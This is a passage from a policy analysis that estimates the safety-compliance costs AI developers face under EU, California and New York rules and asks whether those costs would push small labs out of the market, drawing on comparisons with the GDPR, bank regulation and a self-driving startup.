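All the security costs in the table are invented. Each security employee costs $400,000 a year. The small lab needs ten of them if it runs its own data centre, five if it rents, and two if it publishes its weights. The large company employs 125 security staff, 5 percent of its workforce. The cloud provider adds 2 percent to the computing bill for a more secure site, which a lab that publishes its weights does not need.

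| Yearly cost | Small lab, own data centre | Small lab, rented computers | Small lab, published weights | Large company, own data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | $4 million | $2 million | $0.8 million | $50 million |
| Site security | $2 million | $0.6 million | – | $30 million |
| Outside experts who try to break in | $1 million | $1 million | – | $1 million |
| Total | $7 million | $3.6 million | $0.8 million | $81 million |
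| Share of total spending | 14% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

If the small lab has its own data centre, it pays almost nine times as large a share of its spending as the large company does. Renting halves the lab's share, but it is still more than four times the large company's. The gap closes only if the lab publishes its weights. The scale elasticity between the small lab and the large company is 0.53 if the lab has its own data centre and 0.68 if it rents, so on these assumptions the cost is far from entirely fixed.

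A research slowdown would narrow the gap further. If security measures cost each developer another 2 percent of its spending in lost work, the total rises to 16 percent of spending for the small lab with its own data centre, 9.2 percent if it rents, and 3.6 percent for the large company. The share for the small lab with its own data centre is then a little over four times the large company's, down from almost nine times. A rule requiring SL3 would add less than these full costs, because both developers have commercial reasons to protect secret weights.

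In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn that very strict security standards may favour rich companies and keep smaller ones out. They studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and recommend matching requirements to a firm's risk and its capacity to comply. These criteria conflict for the small lab in this example, because its budget would justify a lighter standard but its model is capable enough to need the same standard as the large company's.

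## Projections of the total compliance bill for AI developers

A developer's compliance bill includes tests, outside evaluators and paperwork as well as weight security. Several organisations have estimated the total or a large part of it, mostly for draft legislation that lawmakers later changed.

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* deals more directly than any other estimate with general-purpose models of different sizes. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, published it in December 2023, while EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which The Future Society considered the most demanding version under discussion. The Future Society called the cost negligible and recommended stricter duties than the negotiators were then considering.

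### The three parts of the estimate

For the first part, internal evaluation, The Future Society assumed that a developer would need five extra employees for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 operations. Three would be operations and legal staff at €200,000 a year, and two would be red-teamers at €424,906, the top salary in an Anthropic job advertisement. It also assumed that the work would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute, or 5.3 months at 10^26 operations.

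The Future Society estimated that an outside evaluation would take one month for most models and three months for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Each month would require ten days of an expert's time at $3,000 a day and the work of one and a half of the developer's own employees. The evaluator would also charge a flat €30,000, a figure based on the cost of safety approvals for products such as cars, medical devices and building materials. One evaluation would therefore cost about €92,000 for a smaller model and €216,000 for a larger one. The Future Society expected 10 percent of the smaller models and 90 percent of the larger ones to fail the first time and need a second evaluation.

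The last part covers technical documentation and a quality management system (the procedures and records a company uses to check its own work). It costs €360,000 whatever the size of the model.

| | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
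| Total bill | €824,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €1,992.5 million |
| Compliance share | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The Future Society calculated these shares by dividing the compliance bill by the sum of the investment and the bill. Dividing by the investment alone raises the smaller model's share to 1.36 percent and hardly changes the larger model's.

### A low elasticity built from assumptions

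Investment rises about 33-fold between the two models, while the bill rises only about 1.7-fold. The scale elasticity is therefore:

e = ln(1,414/824) / ln(1,992.5/60.7) ≈ 0.15

At this elasticity, a developer that invests ten times as much pays about 43 percent more for compliance. At the banks' elasticity of about 0.7, over a similar range of sizes, it would pay about five times as much. If AI compliance costs rose as fast with size as the banks' did, compliance for the larger model would cost about €9.2 million instead of €1.4 million.

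The two elasticities rest on different kinds of evidence. The bank elasticity is based on what nearly 500 banks reported spending. The Future Society consulted experts at AI companies and testing organisations but did not compare the compliance costs of small and large developers. Its elasticity is low because it assumed that documentation costs the same for every model and that the cost of internal evaluation grows slowly with compute.

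If internal evaluation took twice as long for each tenfold increase in compute, instead of a third longer as assumed here, the elasticity would be 0.28. To match the banks' elasticity, the work would have to take almost five times as long with each tenfold increase. That seems like a large increase for one model, but a leading company may also have to test many versions and uses that a small lab would not offer.

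The estimate could also understate the disadvantage of being small. The Future Society assumed that every affected company already had a red-teaming system, so it counted only the extra staff. That was reasonable in 2023, when it found only six companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, that had trained models with between 10^24 and 10^25 operations. A newcomer without a red team would also have to pay for one, which would raise the smaller bill and lower the elasticity further.

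### Larger bills and smaller budgets

The 1.34 percent figure depends as much on the assumed investment as on the compliance bill. The assumed investment in the smaller model is €60.7 million, about two thirds of which is labour. The Future Society took half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022, about €41.4 million, as the labour cost for models of every size. It therefore assumes that the smaller developer spends as much on staff as OpenAI spent to produce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but trains a model with about a twentieth of the compute.

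The rest is mostly the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware, even though a developer can reuse them for its next model. The Future Society argued that frontier companies often had to buy chips because cloud providers could not rent them large enough clusters. That may have been true of the leading companies, but a small lab that rents computers for a few weeks invests far less.

*SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites expert estimates that a training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. The Future Society's investment figure for such a model is more than 20 times as high. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, The Future Society puts the compliance bill at about €981,000. That bill is 0.42 percent of its investment figure for the model, but about a tenth of the roughly $10 million that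 the computing alone would have cost at 2023 prices.

The table shows how the share changes with a larger bill or a smaller budget. The last two budgets are hypothetical, and the shares are percentages of investment alone.

| Training compute | Investment | Original bill | Ten times the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | €1,992.5 million | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 10^25 | €234.5 million | 0.42% | 4.2% |
| 10^24 | €60.7 million | 1.4% | 13.6% |
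| 10^24 | €20 million | 4.1% | 41% |
| 10^24 | €5 million | 16% | 165% |

Compliance costs would remain negligible for the largest model even if the true bill were ten times the estimate. For the smaller model, whether they are negligible depends on the developer's budget. A lab with 20 employees at €200,000 each and €1 million of rented computing would invest €5 million, and even the original estimate would add 16 percent to that.

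A tenfold bill is high but not absurd. If the smaller lab also employed five security staff and two embedded evaluators, at $400,000 per person, and ran a $235,000 study with novices in each of three risk areas, its bill would rise by about $3.5 million, to roughly five times the original.

The EU AI Act requires documentation for smaller general-purpose models too, but the safety duties in all three main laws normally start well above 10^24 operations. The last three rows therefore show what would happen if lawmakers lowered the thresholds for those duties. A more realistic case is a small lab that reaches the European threshold of 10^25 on a budget of €20 million. The original compliance bill would take 4.9 percent of its investment, and ten times that bill would take almost half.

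Such labs become more likely as computing gets cheaper. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a lab build an equally capable model with fewer operations, which may keep it below the threshold.

### What the estimate leaves out

Article 28b required an appropriate level of cybersecurity, but The Future Society's estimate has no item for protecting model weights. Its items for evaluators and documentation might cover checking and describing a developer's security, but they don't cover guards, isolated servers or security staff. Five security employees at $400,000 each would cost $2 million, more than twice the whole bill for the smaller model.

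The estimate also leaves out the cost of computing for tests and of monitoring a model once customers use it. Standard agent benchmarks cost little to run compared with an €824,000 bill, but monitoring a popular model can cost far more.

The Future Society called its estimate an upper bound because negotiators were considering weaker rules than Article 28b. The final Act did limit its safety duties to the most advanced models, which spares most smaller developers. But it also requires developers of those models to report serious incidents and protect the models against cyber and physical attack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the safety chapter of the Code of Practice goes far beyond current industry practice. If so, the added cost could be well above the 2023 estimate even for a company that already tests its models.

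The estimate also covers only one model. A developer that releases four models a year may need four sets of evaluations, but it needs only one quality management system. The Future Society counts the full €360,000 for documentation and quality management for every model, which overstates the cost for a company with several. It also leaves out the yearly cost of keeping the system running.

### The European Commission's figures for AI products

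The European Commission estimated the cost of its original proposal in 2021. That proposal covered high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The summary table in *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* puts the one-off cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per application. Verifying compliance adds €3,000 to €7,500, and recurring costs are €5,000 to €8,000.

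These figures depend heavily on what companies would have done without the law. The calculation started from five costs totaling about €29,300, or 17 percent of the €170,000 assumed cost of an average AI product. The Commission excluded €10,700 for accuracy and robustness, because a competent company makes sure its product works anyway, and €7,800 for human oversight, because the customer bears that cost. It counted only about two thirds of the remaining €10,800, since companies would do some of this work without a law. The resulting €6,000 to €7,000 is about 4 percent of the product's cost.

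CEPS, a think tank that had worked on the underlying study, explained in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17 percent applies only to a company that does not yet meet any of the requirements. CEPS was responding to a claim by the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS thought the Center had probably applied the 17 percent to all AI investment, although only about a tenth of AI systems would count as high-risk.

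The largest disagreement for a small company is over the quality management system. CEPS estimated that a new one costs between €193,000 and €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The Commission did not count this cost. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had such a system, so including it would be "misleading".

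That may be true of an established maker of medical devices, but a startup may have no such system. Its one-off bill could be around 30 to 50 times the Commission's €6,000 to €7,000. The Future Society attributes its figure of €330,000 to the Commission's assessment, but the number matches the top of CEPS's range. CEPS adds that a company spends less on each new product once the system exists, which favours firms with many products.

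The Commission's method multiplies the hours needed for each task by a standard wage. This makes the assumptions easy to check, but the resulting estimate is for an average product at an average firm. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the underlying study for calculating the total cost without examining whether small firms would bear more of it.

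The Commission accepted that small firms would find the cost harder to absorb, and that a large firm could spread the work of learning the rules over more products. But it argued that most of the cost recurs with every new application, so a large firm would not save much on each one. A single bill of €6,000 to €7,000 equals nearly 4 percent of the annual value added by the average small or medium-sized European firm, compared with less than 0.01 percent for the average large firm.

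The 2021 figures are of little use for estimating what a frontier developer pays, because they describe a €170,000 product under different rules. They are more useful for showing how much the choice of baseline matters, since the same set of costs came to 17 percent on one baseline and 4 percent on another.

### Official estimates in California, New York and Washington

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' fiscal analysis, *SB 53* (2025), estimates the bill's cost to the state but not to developers. It covers a July 2025 draft that still required outside audits. The state's justice department expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight staff. Another agency asked for $2.5 million to plan a public computing cluster.

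Even the justice department's figure is out of date, because amendments in September sent incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead (California Legislature, 2025).

New York will charge large developers for supervising them, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, does not give an amount. If the new supervisory office cost $2 million a year and five companies split this equally, each would pay $400,000, which is less than 0.08 percent of revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. A developer's own spending on tests and security would probably be much larger.

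In 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies with very large models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total, for "between zero and 15 companies". The hours per company depend on how many would have to report, which the agency did not know. That total would average 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each for five.

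### Hours estimated by language models

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025), who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers. The models estimated how many hours a company would need to comply with the federal reporting rule and two Californian privacy rules.

| Rule | Official hours, first year | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
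|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting on advanced AI | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that official estimates are systematically too low, but the first-year figures only partly support this. For the federal rule, ChatGPT's estimate of the work was lower than the official figure, Grok's was close to it, and Claude's was more than three times as high. ChatGPT's range for automated decisions was also lower than the officials' range. For later years, all three models' estimates were higher than those of California's officials.

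The larger problem is that nobody had measured the hours spent on compliance. A language model's estimate may be higher than an official one because the official estimate omits something, or because the model was trained on text from law firms and consultants who sell compliance services.

Official estimates are not a reliable standard either. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Errors in both directions are a reason to distrust individual estimates, but they do not show that officials usually guess too low. Rinehart calls all these estimates "heroic" and presents the language models' answers as a rough check.

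Hourly rates can matter as much as hours. California's economists priced privacy risk assessments at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 for 120 hours. Rinehart points out that a small business may have to hire a consultant at $148 an hour, which raises the cost to $17,760. If larger firms can use their own staff, the small firm pays more than twice as much for the same work, a difference that doesn't appear in an estimate of hours alone.

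*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) used a similar method for the June 2025 draft of the RAISE Act, which still required outside audits. The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $400,000 a year for an employee who works 1,800 hours, the first year would cost between about $240,000 and $620,000. That is at most 0.12 percent of revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

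A published answer from Claude, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, shows how unreliable such totals can be. It estimates 2,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year, but the eight duties it lists add up to 1,900 to 2,600. For later years it estimates 1,200 to 1,600 hours, but the listed items add up to 800 to 1,115, so the upper end of the estimate is more than 40 percent too high.

Nearly all the hours in that answer are for writing policies, training staff, preparing for audits and filing reports. It includes 200 to 300 hours for developing technical protocols but nothing for carrying out the evaluations. A single study with 392 novices working 20 hours each would take 7,840 hours of their time, nearly three times the highest first-year estimate in Rinehart's exercise. A language model can produce a useful checklist of paperwork, but its hour estimates are guesses and omit much of the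 expensive work.

### What developers disclose

The state laws will not necessarily produce actual cost figures to replace these projections, because a large developer can publish everything the laws require without revealing how many people did the work or what it cost.

Some developers have given figures for part of their costs. OpenAI's figure for monitoring is an overhead of 20 percent. At that rate, monitoring €4.1 million of computing would cost €820,000, as much as the entire compliance bill The Future Society projected for the smaller model. But OpenAI introduced its monitoring in response to a breach, so it is unclear how much of the cost any law added. The same is true of Anthropic's estimate for its security staff, because the company was following a standard it had set itself.

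To replace the assumed elasticity of 0.15 with a measured one, researchers would need to know how much at least one small developer and one large one spend on the same duty. They would also need to know what each company was doing before the duty applied.

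## Whether safety costs would push small AI labs out of the market

Without measured costs, the claim that safety duties will drive small labs out of the market rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Small labs owe the duties.
2. Most of the cost is fixed.
3. The cost is large compared with what a lab spends anyway on chips, staff and data.
4. Labs cannot share the work, buy it from a specialist or hand it to AI.
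5. Labs that bear the cost close, sell or stop training their own models.

All five have to hold for the same lab. That requirement is hard to meet because the safety laws don't cover most labs with small budgets, and most of the labs they do cover have large budgets.

### Coverage and the fixed share of the cost

The best evidence that small labs owe the duties comes from Europe, where the compute threshold has no revenue test and gets cheaper to reach every year. Legislators may also regulate products that need little computing, such as AI companions, which Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) discuss on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law. These chatbots are now among the main concerns of US state legislatures, and a law on them could reach very small developers. But California and New York require little of a lab with $500 million or less in revenue, so for now a small lab owes the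 full duties only if it crosses the European threshold and sells in the EU.

There is a good case that costs are mostly fixed for studies with human participants and for defences against a particular kind of thief. The case is weak for monitoring, whose cost grows with use, and for research slowdowns, which take up a percentage of everyone's work.

Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, simulate how a fixed compliance cost affects profits. Their hypothetical startup has $2 million in revenue and pays $200,000 in fixed compliance costs plus 5 percent of revenue. If the fixed part triples, the startup's operating margin falls from 13 percent to minus 7 percent, while the margin of a hypothetical "tech giant" falls only from 22 to 20 percent. That giant has just $20 million in revenue, and for a company with $20 billion the drop would be 0.002 percentage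 points. Wu and Liu assumed the $200,000 fixed cost, so the simulation is not evidence that real compliance costs are fixed.

Frazier gives a more modest example in the podcast. Updating a privacy policy may cost a startup $5,000 in legal fees, and the average startup spends about $55,000 a month. The fees would be about 9 percent of one month's spending but less than 1 percent of a year's.

### Compliance next to chips, staff and data

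The hypothetical lab from earlier has 50 employees and spends $50 million a year, including $30 million on rented computing. In this example, it works at the frontier, releases one model a year and must meet the European duties. The table combines its hypothetical security budget with the testing and documentation costs already discussed, at about $1.15 to the euro.

| Yearly compliance item | Cost |
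|---|---|
| Weight security on rented computers | $3.6 million |
| Studies with novices in three risk areas | $0.7 million |
| Outside evaluation | $0.5 million |
| Documentation and quality management | $0.4 million |
| Agent benchmarks, eight runs each | $0.1 million |
| Total | $5.3 million |

The total is 10.6 percent of the lab's spending. It would pay for 13 researchers at $400,000 each, which is a lot for a company with 50 employees. This is the strongest argument that compliance is a serious barrier.

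However, computing costs almost six times as much as the $5.3 million safety bill, so an 18 percent fall in its price would save enough to cover the whole bill. Data can also cost more than some of the safety work. For example, 10,000 training examples written by experts at an assumed $100 each would cost $1 million, more than the three studies with novices. The $5.3 million includes security and testing that the lab would pay for even without a law.

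Frontier labs have often needed far more than $50 million. In the newsletter article *Bitter Lessons From HALO'd Companies*, mhdempsey recalls that Inflection, a chatbot startup, raised $1.3 billion and planned to use about 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that even this was not enough. The compliance cost in the table is 0.4 percent of that $1.3 billion.

A lower threshold for the frontier safety duties would threaten a small lab well behind the frontier much more than the current laws do. The lab in the earlier example, with 20 employees and a budget of €5 million, owes none of these duties. If a customer asked for test results, eight runs of the nine benchmarks and three weeks of red-teaming would cost it about $59,000, or 1 percent of its budget. If lawmakers extended the full duties to it, the bill that The Future Society projected would equal the pay of four employees.

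It also has a commercial problem that exists without any regulation. Its customers can download models that may be better than its own.

### Why small labs have sold or stopped training

Several startups gave up leading their own model research in 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that Character.AI's two founders and around 30 of its researchers moved to Google that August. The company stayed in business but said it would use other developers' models for its chatbots. Fortune compares this with Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's deals with Adept and Covariant earlier that year.

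All of these deals came more than a year before California enacted SB 53. The founders could have anticipated regulation, as some bank owners may have after Dodd-Frank. But mhdempsey attributes Inflection's decline to its inability to match competitors' capital, computing, distribution and talent, and money for compliance staff would not have solved any of these problems.

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, likewise attributes the consolidation of that period to the high cost of building a model lab. It named five groups as "finalists": Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, Google, Meta, and xAI. But high entry costs did not close the market permanently. A year later, new competitors had appeared, including SSI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek, which presented their talent as a bigger advantage than computing power.

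The largest recent merger of smaller developers also seems to be mainly about scale and sales. Cohere, of Toronto, and Aleph Alpha, of Heidelberg, signed a merger agreement in September 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, puts Cohere's 2025 revenue at $240 million, about half the threshold for the stricter duties in California and New York. Aleph Alpha had raised only about $126 million in venture funding. The German retail group Schwarz plans to invest about $573 million in the merged company.

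Aleph Alpha had already moved from frontier models to software that helps customers use AI, according to the Chinese financial news report *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (中财网, 2026). Aleph Alpha's revenue was less than €1 million in 2023. Cohere presents its merger with Aleph Alpha as a way to combine research, products and public-sector partnerships in a company with more than 1,000 employees.

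Regulation may even help these companies find customers. According to the Chinese report, both see growing demand for AI that businesses can run on their own computers while meeting local rules. European regulation evidently did not deter investors in Mistral, a French developer that, according to the same report, had just raised €3 billion at a valuation of over €21 billion. The $5.3 million bill would be about 0.15 percent of that funding.

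Running costs can change a startup's finances far more than compliance costs would. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that spending on AI models cut the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, from about 50 percent to minus 50 percent by June 2026. The margin became positive again after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights. High model costs have therefore led some startups to stop developing models and others to start adapting models themselves.

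### Which compliance work AI can take over

Sharing tests and renting secure computers already reduce compliance costs for small labs. Wu and Liu propose going further with "compliance as a service", in which a specialist learns the rules once and sells its help to many startups. The bank surveys suggest this would have limits, since consultants did not remove small banks' disadvantage. A specialist that does most of the work with AI might do better, because it would need fewer paid hours to learn about each client.

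*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, predicts that AI agents will do a growing share of the compliance tasks that people do on computers. Agents could run evaluations, attack other models to find their faults, and watch for security incidents. They could also follow changes in the law, turn them into internal procedures, train employees, file transparency reports, and answer regulators' questions. Much of cybersecurity could also be automated.

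People have to do some of the work. A software agent cannot guard a data centre or satisfy a rule that requires human red-teamers, and a study of how much a model helps novices needs human participants.

AI cannot shorten a mandatory wait before release either. But O'Keefe suggests in the podcast that AI might let people learn as much about a model in three months as they would otherwise learn in six. A small lab would benefit only if lawmakers then shortened the wait.

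If AI did all the documentation in the table and half the work of the security staff and of the outside experts who try to break in, the cost would fall from $5.3 million to $3.4 million, not counting the cost of running the AI. That remainder is 6.8 percent of the lab's spending. Most of the cost would remain because the lab would still have to pay for guards, secure sites, outside evaluators and study participants.

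Large labs would save money too, perhaps sooner, because they have engineers to build compliance tools and can run their own models at cost. A small lab catches up only if someone sells a good tool at a fair price. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore suggest subsidies for small labs and public support for building the tools. They also suggest that regulators might approve such tools only when several vendors offer them, so that no single vendor can charge whatever it likes.

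### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier's main proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until software can do most of the compliance work at a low price. Their example is a fine for exporting certain model weights without permission. The rule would apply to a model that cost more than $10 million to train and that, compared with internet access alone, makes a person without advanced training at least 50 percent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or halves the cost of doing so.

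The rule would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found an automated system that

- determines whether the law covers a model
- wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of models that are not covered, and misses no more than 1 percent of those that are
- is available to every affected company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model
- summarizes its analysis clearly enough for a person to check

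All the numbers are placeholders. A $10,000 test would add at most 0.1 percent to the cost of training a covered model. The test's cost would still be fixed, but too small to matter to any company that could afford the training. A compute or revenue threshold, by contrast, exempts companies below it but does not cap the cost for those above it.

The proposal's weak point is the evidence the Secretary would need. To be 95 percent confident that a system misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, the department would have to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch all of them. There may not be that many. Proving that a model is dangerous also takes the expensive human study the system is supposed to replace. A study able to detect a rise from 10 to 15 percent would cost about $820,000 in participants' pay, so studying 300 models would cost almost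 $250 million.

The rule might never take effect unless a government pays this cost once on behalf of every lab or the Secretary accepts weaker evidence. O'Keefe and Frazier concede that it would be hard to measure how much a tool saves. They also concede that dangerous models might arrive before the tools do, in which case the trigger would leave the public unprotected for longer.

Companies could also train models to pass the automated test without making them safer, as Rozenshtein objects in the podcast. Frazier replies that the software would only do reporting work in the background, so a company would gain nothing by changing its behaviour. But some of their own proposals would reward a company for gaming the test. In the export example, passing the test frees a company from the law. Their paper also suggests that companies using approved tools might face fewer inspections or get a legal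 presumption that they complied.

### App exits after the EU's data protection law

New York's law has not yet taken effect and California's is little more than a year old, so the closest evidence on whether firms leave the market comes from other regulation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 25 May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data. Like most banking rules, it applies to small firms as well as large ones.

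In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. Every quarter, they checked which apps were available and how many ratings each had received, as a measure of use. They often discovered new apps months after launch, which would have made recent launches look rarer than they were. To correct for this, they compared groups of apps that had had equal time to be found.

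Between late 2017 and the end of 2018, the number of apps fell by about 32 percent from 2.8 million. Launches of new apps fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, so the missing apps included ones that people would have used.

Janßen and colleagues had no control group, because the law affects any app with users in the EU. Among developers in the EU, 42 percent of apps disappeared in the following year, compared with 38 to 50 percent across six countries outside it. The researchers read the similar rates as a sign that the law had worldwide effects, but a cause other than the law could also explain them.

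In *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, a reply also published by the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns (2022) think Google removed many of the apps. Google announced new technical requirements in December 2017, and in 2018 it began deleting outdated apps for the first time. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day in March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop. Europe also provided less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had removed a third of the apps.

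Some evidence supports Janßen and colleagues. Thirty percent of the apps that asked for sensitive data disappeared within a quarter, compared with 16 percent of the others. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so the difference in exits could be due to the law or to Google's removals.

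The evidence on app launches is stronger, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. Google's clean-up cannot explain that drop, although a maturing app market might. The law probably deterred some developers, but it is much less certain that it removed a third of all apps.

Janßen and colleagues estimated the effect on consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay. This estimate depends on further assumptions.

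| Assumption | Long-run fall in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Main estimate: 47% fewer apps, and nobody can predict which will succeed | 32% |
| Developers can partly predict success | 17.5% |
| Apps are much closer substitutes for one another | About 13% |
| The number of apps falls by only a third | About 20% |

The main estimate is equivalent to a loss of $28.74 per user each year. Janßen and colleagues use earlier studies to value the improvement in privacy at between $1.13 and $11.25. If apps are close substitutes, the loss falls to about $12, little more than the highest estimate of the benefit. The researchers have little confidence in the dollar figures, and note that there may have been too many apps before the law. Kollnig and Binns make the more basic objection that the claim about lost innovation attributes the whole fall in launches to the law.

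Closures of existing apps are a poor guide to what AI labs would do. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3 percent of total use, and a compliance cost of a few hundred dollars can be enough to close an app with little income. The owners of a lab that spends $50 million a year have far more to lose by closing it.

The fall in launches is more worrying. DeepSeek was not among the five finalists that Sequoia Capital named, but became an important competitor soon afterwards. If nobody can predict which new labs will succeed, a rule that deters weak newcomers may also deter a very good one.

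### The costs that PerceptIn reported

Wu and Liu's other evidence comes from PerceptIn, a startup that makes small self-driving vehicles, where Wu was chief operating officer and Liu was chief executive. They report that compliance cost an average of $344,000 per deployment, compared with $150,000 for research and development, and they describe three projects.

| Place | What the company did | Cost |
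|---|---|---|
| China | Rented a test site to develop and demonstrate its own safety tests, as there were no official ones | $300,000 a year |
| A European city | Prepared safety plans for 40 scenarios, taking 400 person-days instead of the expected 20 | $200,000 instead of $10,000 |
| Japan | Spent two years on local projects and publicity to win officials' confidence | $500,000 |

Some of this spending is not strictly compliance cost. The Japanese campaign promoted the company as well as reassuring officials, and that project accounts for half of the $1 million in the table. Wu and Liu contrast their ratio of 2.3 with the 17 percent of product cost in the EU's study of AI products. But the $150,000 covers a single deployment and presumably leaves out most of the earlier work on the vehicles.

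PerceptIn's case shows that compliance can cost a startup more than developing a project. But the company was still deploying vehicles in several countries, so its case is not evidence that such costs drive startups out of the market. The report also has no figures from a larger competitor, so it cannot show economies of scale.

The company's main difficulty was a lack of clear rules. In Europe, each answer its engineers gave led officials to ask more questions. Clear standards might have reduced its costs, and Wu and Liu want an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to set them. The company's experience supports defining duties clearly as much as it supports avoiding heavy ones.

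Self-driving vehicles also need permission before they can earn money. *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (2021), an earlier paper by the same two executives, points out that ordinary software companies can deal with compliance problems gradually through updates, while self-driving startups face them from the first day. Most AI labs are closer to software companies in this respect, but a law requiring approval before each release would move them closer to PerceptIn's position.

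### How bank markets differ

The United States still has several thousand banks, so researchers can compare hundreds of small ones with hundreds of larger ones. Far fewer companies develop general-purpose AI models, so a single merger can greatly change the results of such a comparison. Even if safety duties caused a lab to sell, researchers would find it hard to rule out other causes, such as a failed product or the departure of its founders.

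A small bank can survive higher costs if local borrowers value a banker who knows them, but an AI lab sells over the internet and competes with the makers of the world's best models from its first day. Some labs have a kind of local market, such as governments that want a domestic supplier, but most cannot pass compliance costs on to customers, who can switch to a cheaper model within hours.

Deposit insurance also lets customers keep up to $250,000 in a small US bank without checking whether it is well run, because the government will repay them if it fails. In return, the bank accepts supervision and regular examinations. An AI lab's customers have no such insurance, so they have more reason to ask for evidence of safety. A small lab may therefore recover part of its compliance cost by winning customers who would otherwise choose a better-known developer.

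Examinations and licences also create costs for banks that most AI labs do not have. Bank staff have to prepare for each examination even in a quiet year, and founders need official approval before they can open a bank. Some of the evidence that regulation keeps out new banks therefore reflects the approval process. A new AI lab can start work without a licence, and the main safety duties apply only once it trains a large enough model.

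Finally, a successful lab can outgrow a fixed cost much faster than a bank can. Banks near the $10 billion threshold grew by an average of 7.7 percent a year, and at that rate a firm takes almost 19 years to quadruple in size. Anthropic's spending on computing has been quadrupling every year. If a lab's total spending grew that fast, a fixed cost equal to 10 percent of its spending this year would be 2.5 percent next year. For a lab that cannot raise more money, the cost would stay at 10 percent.
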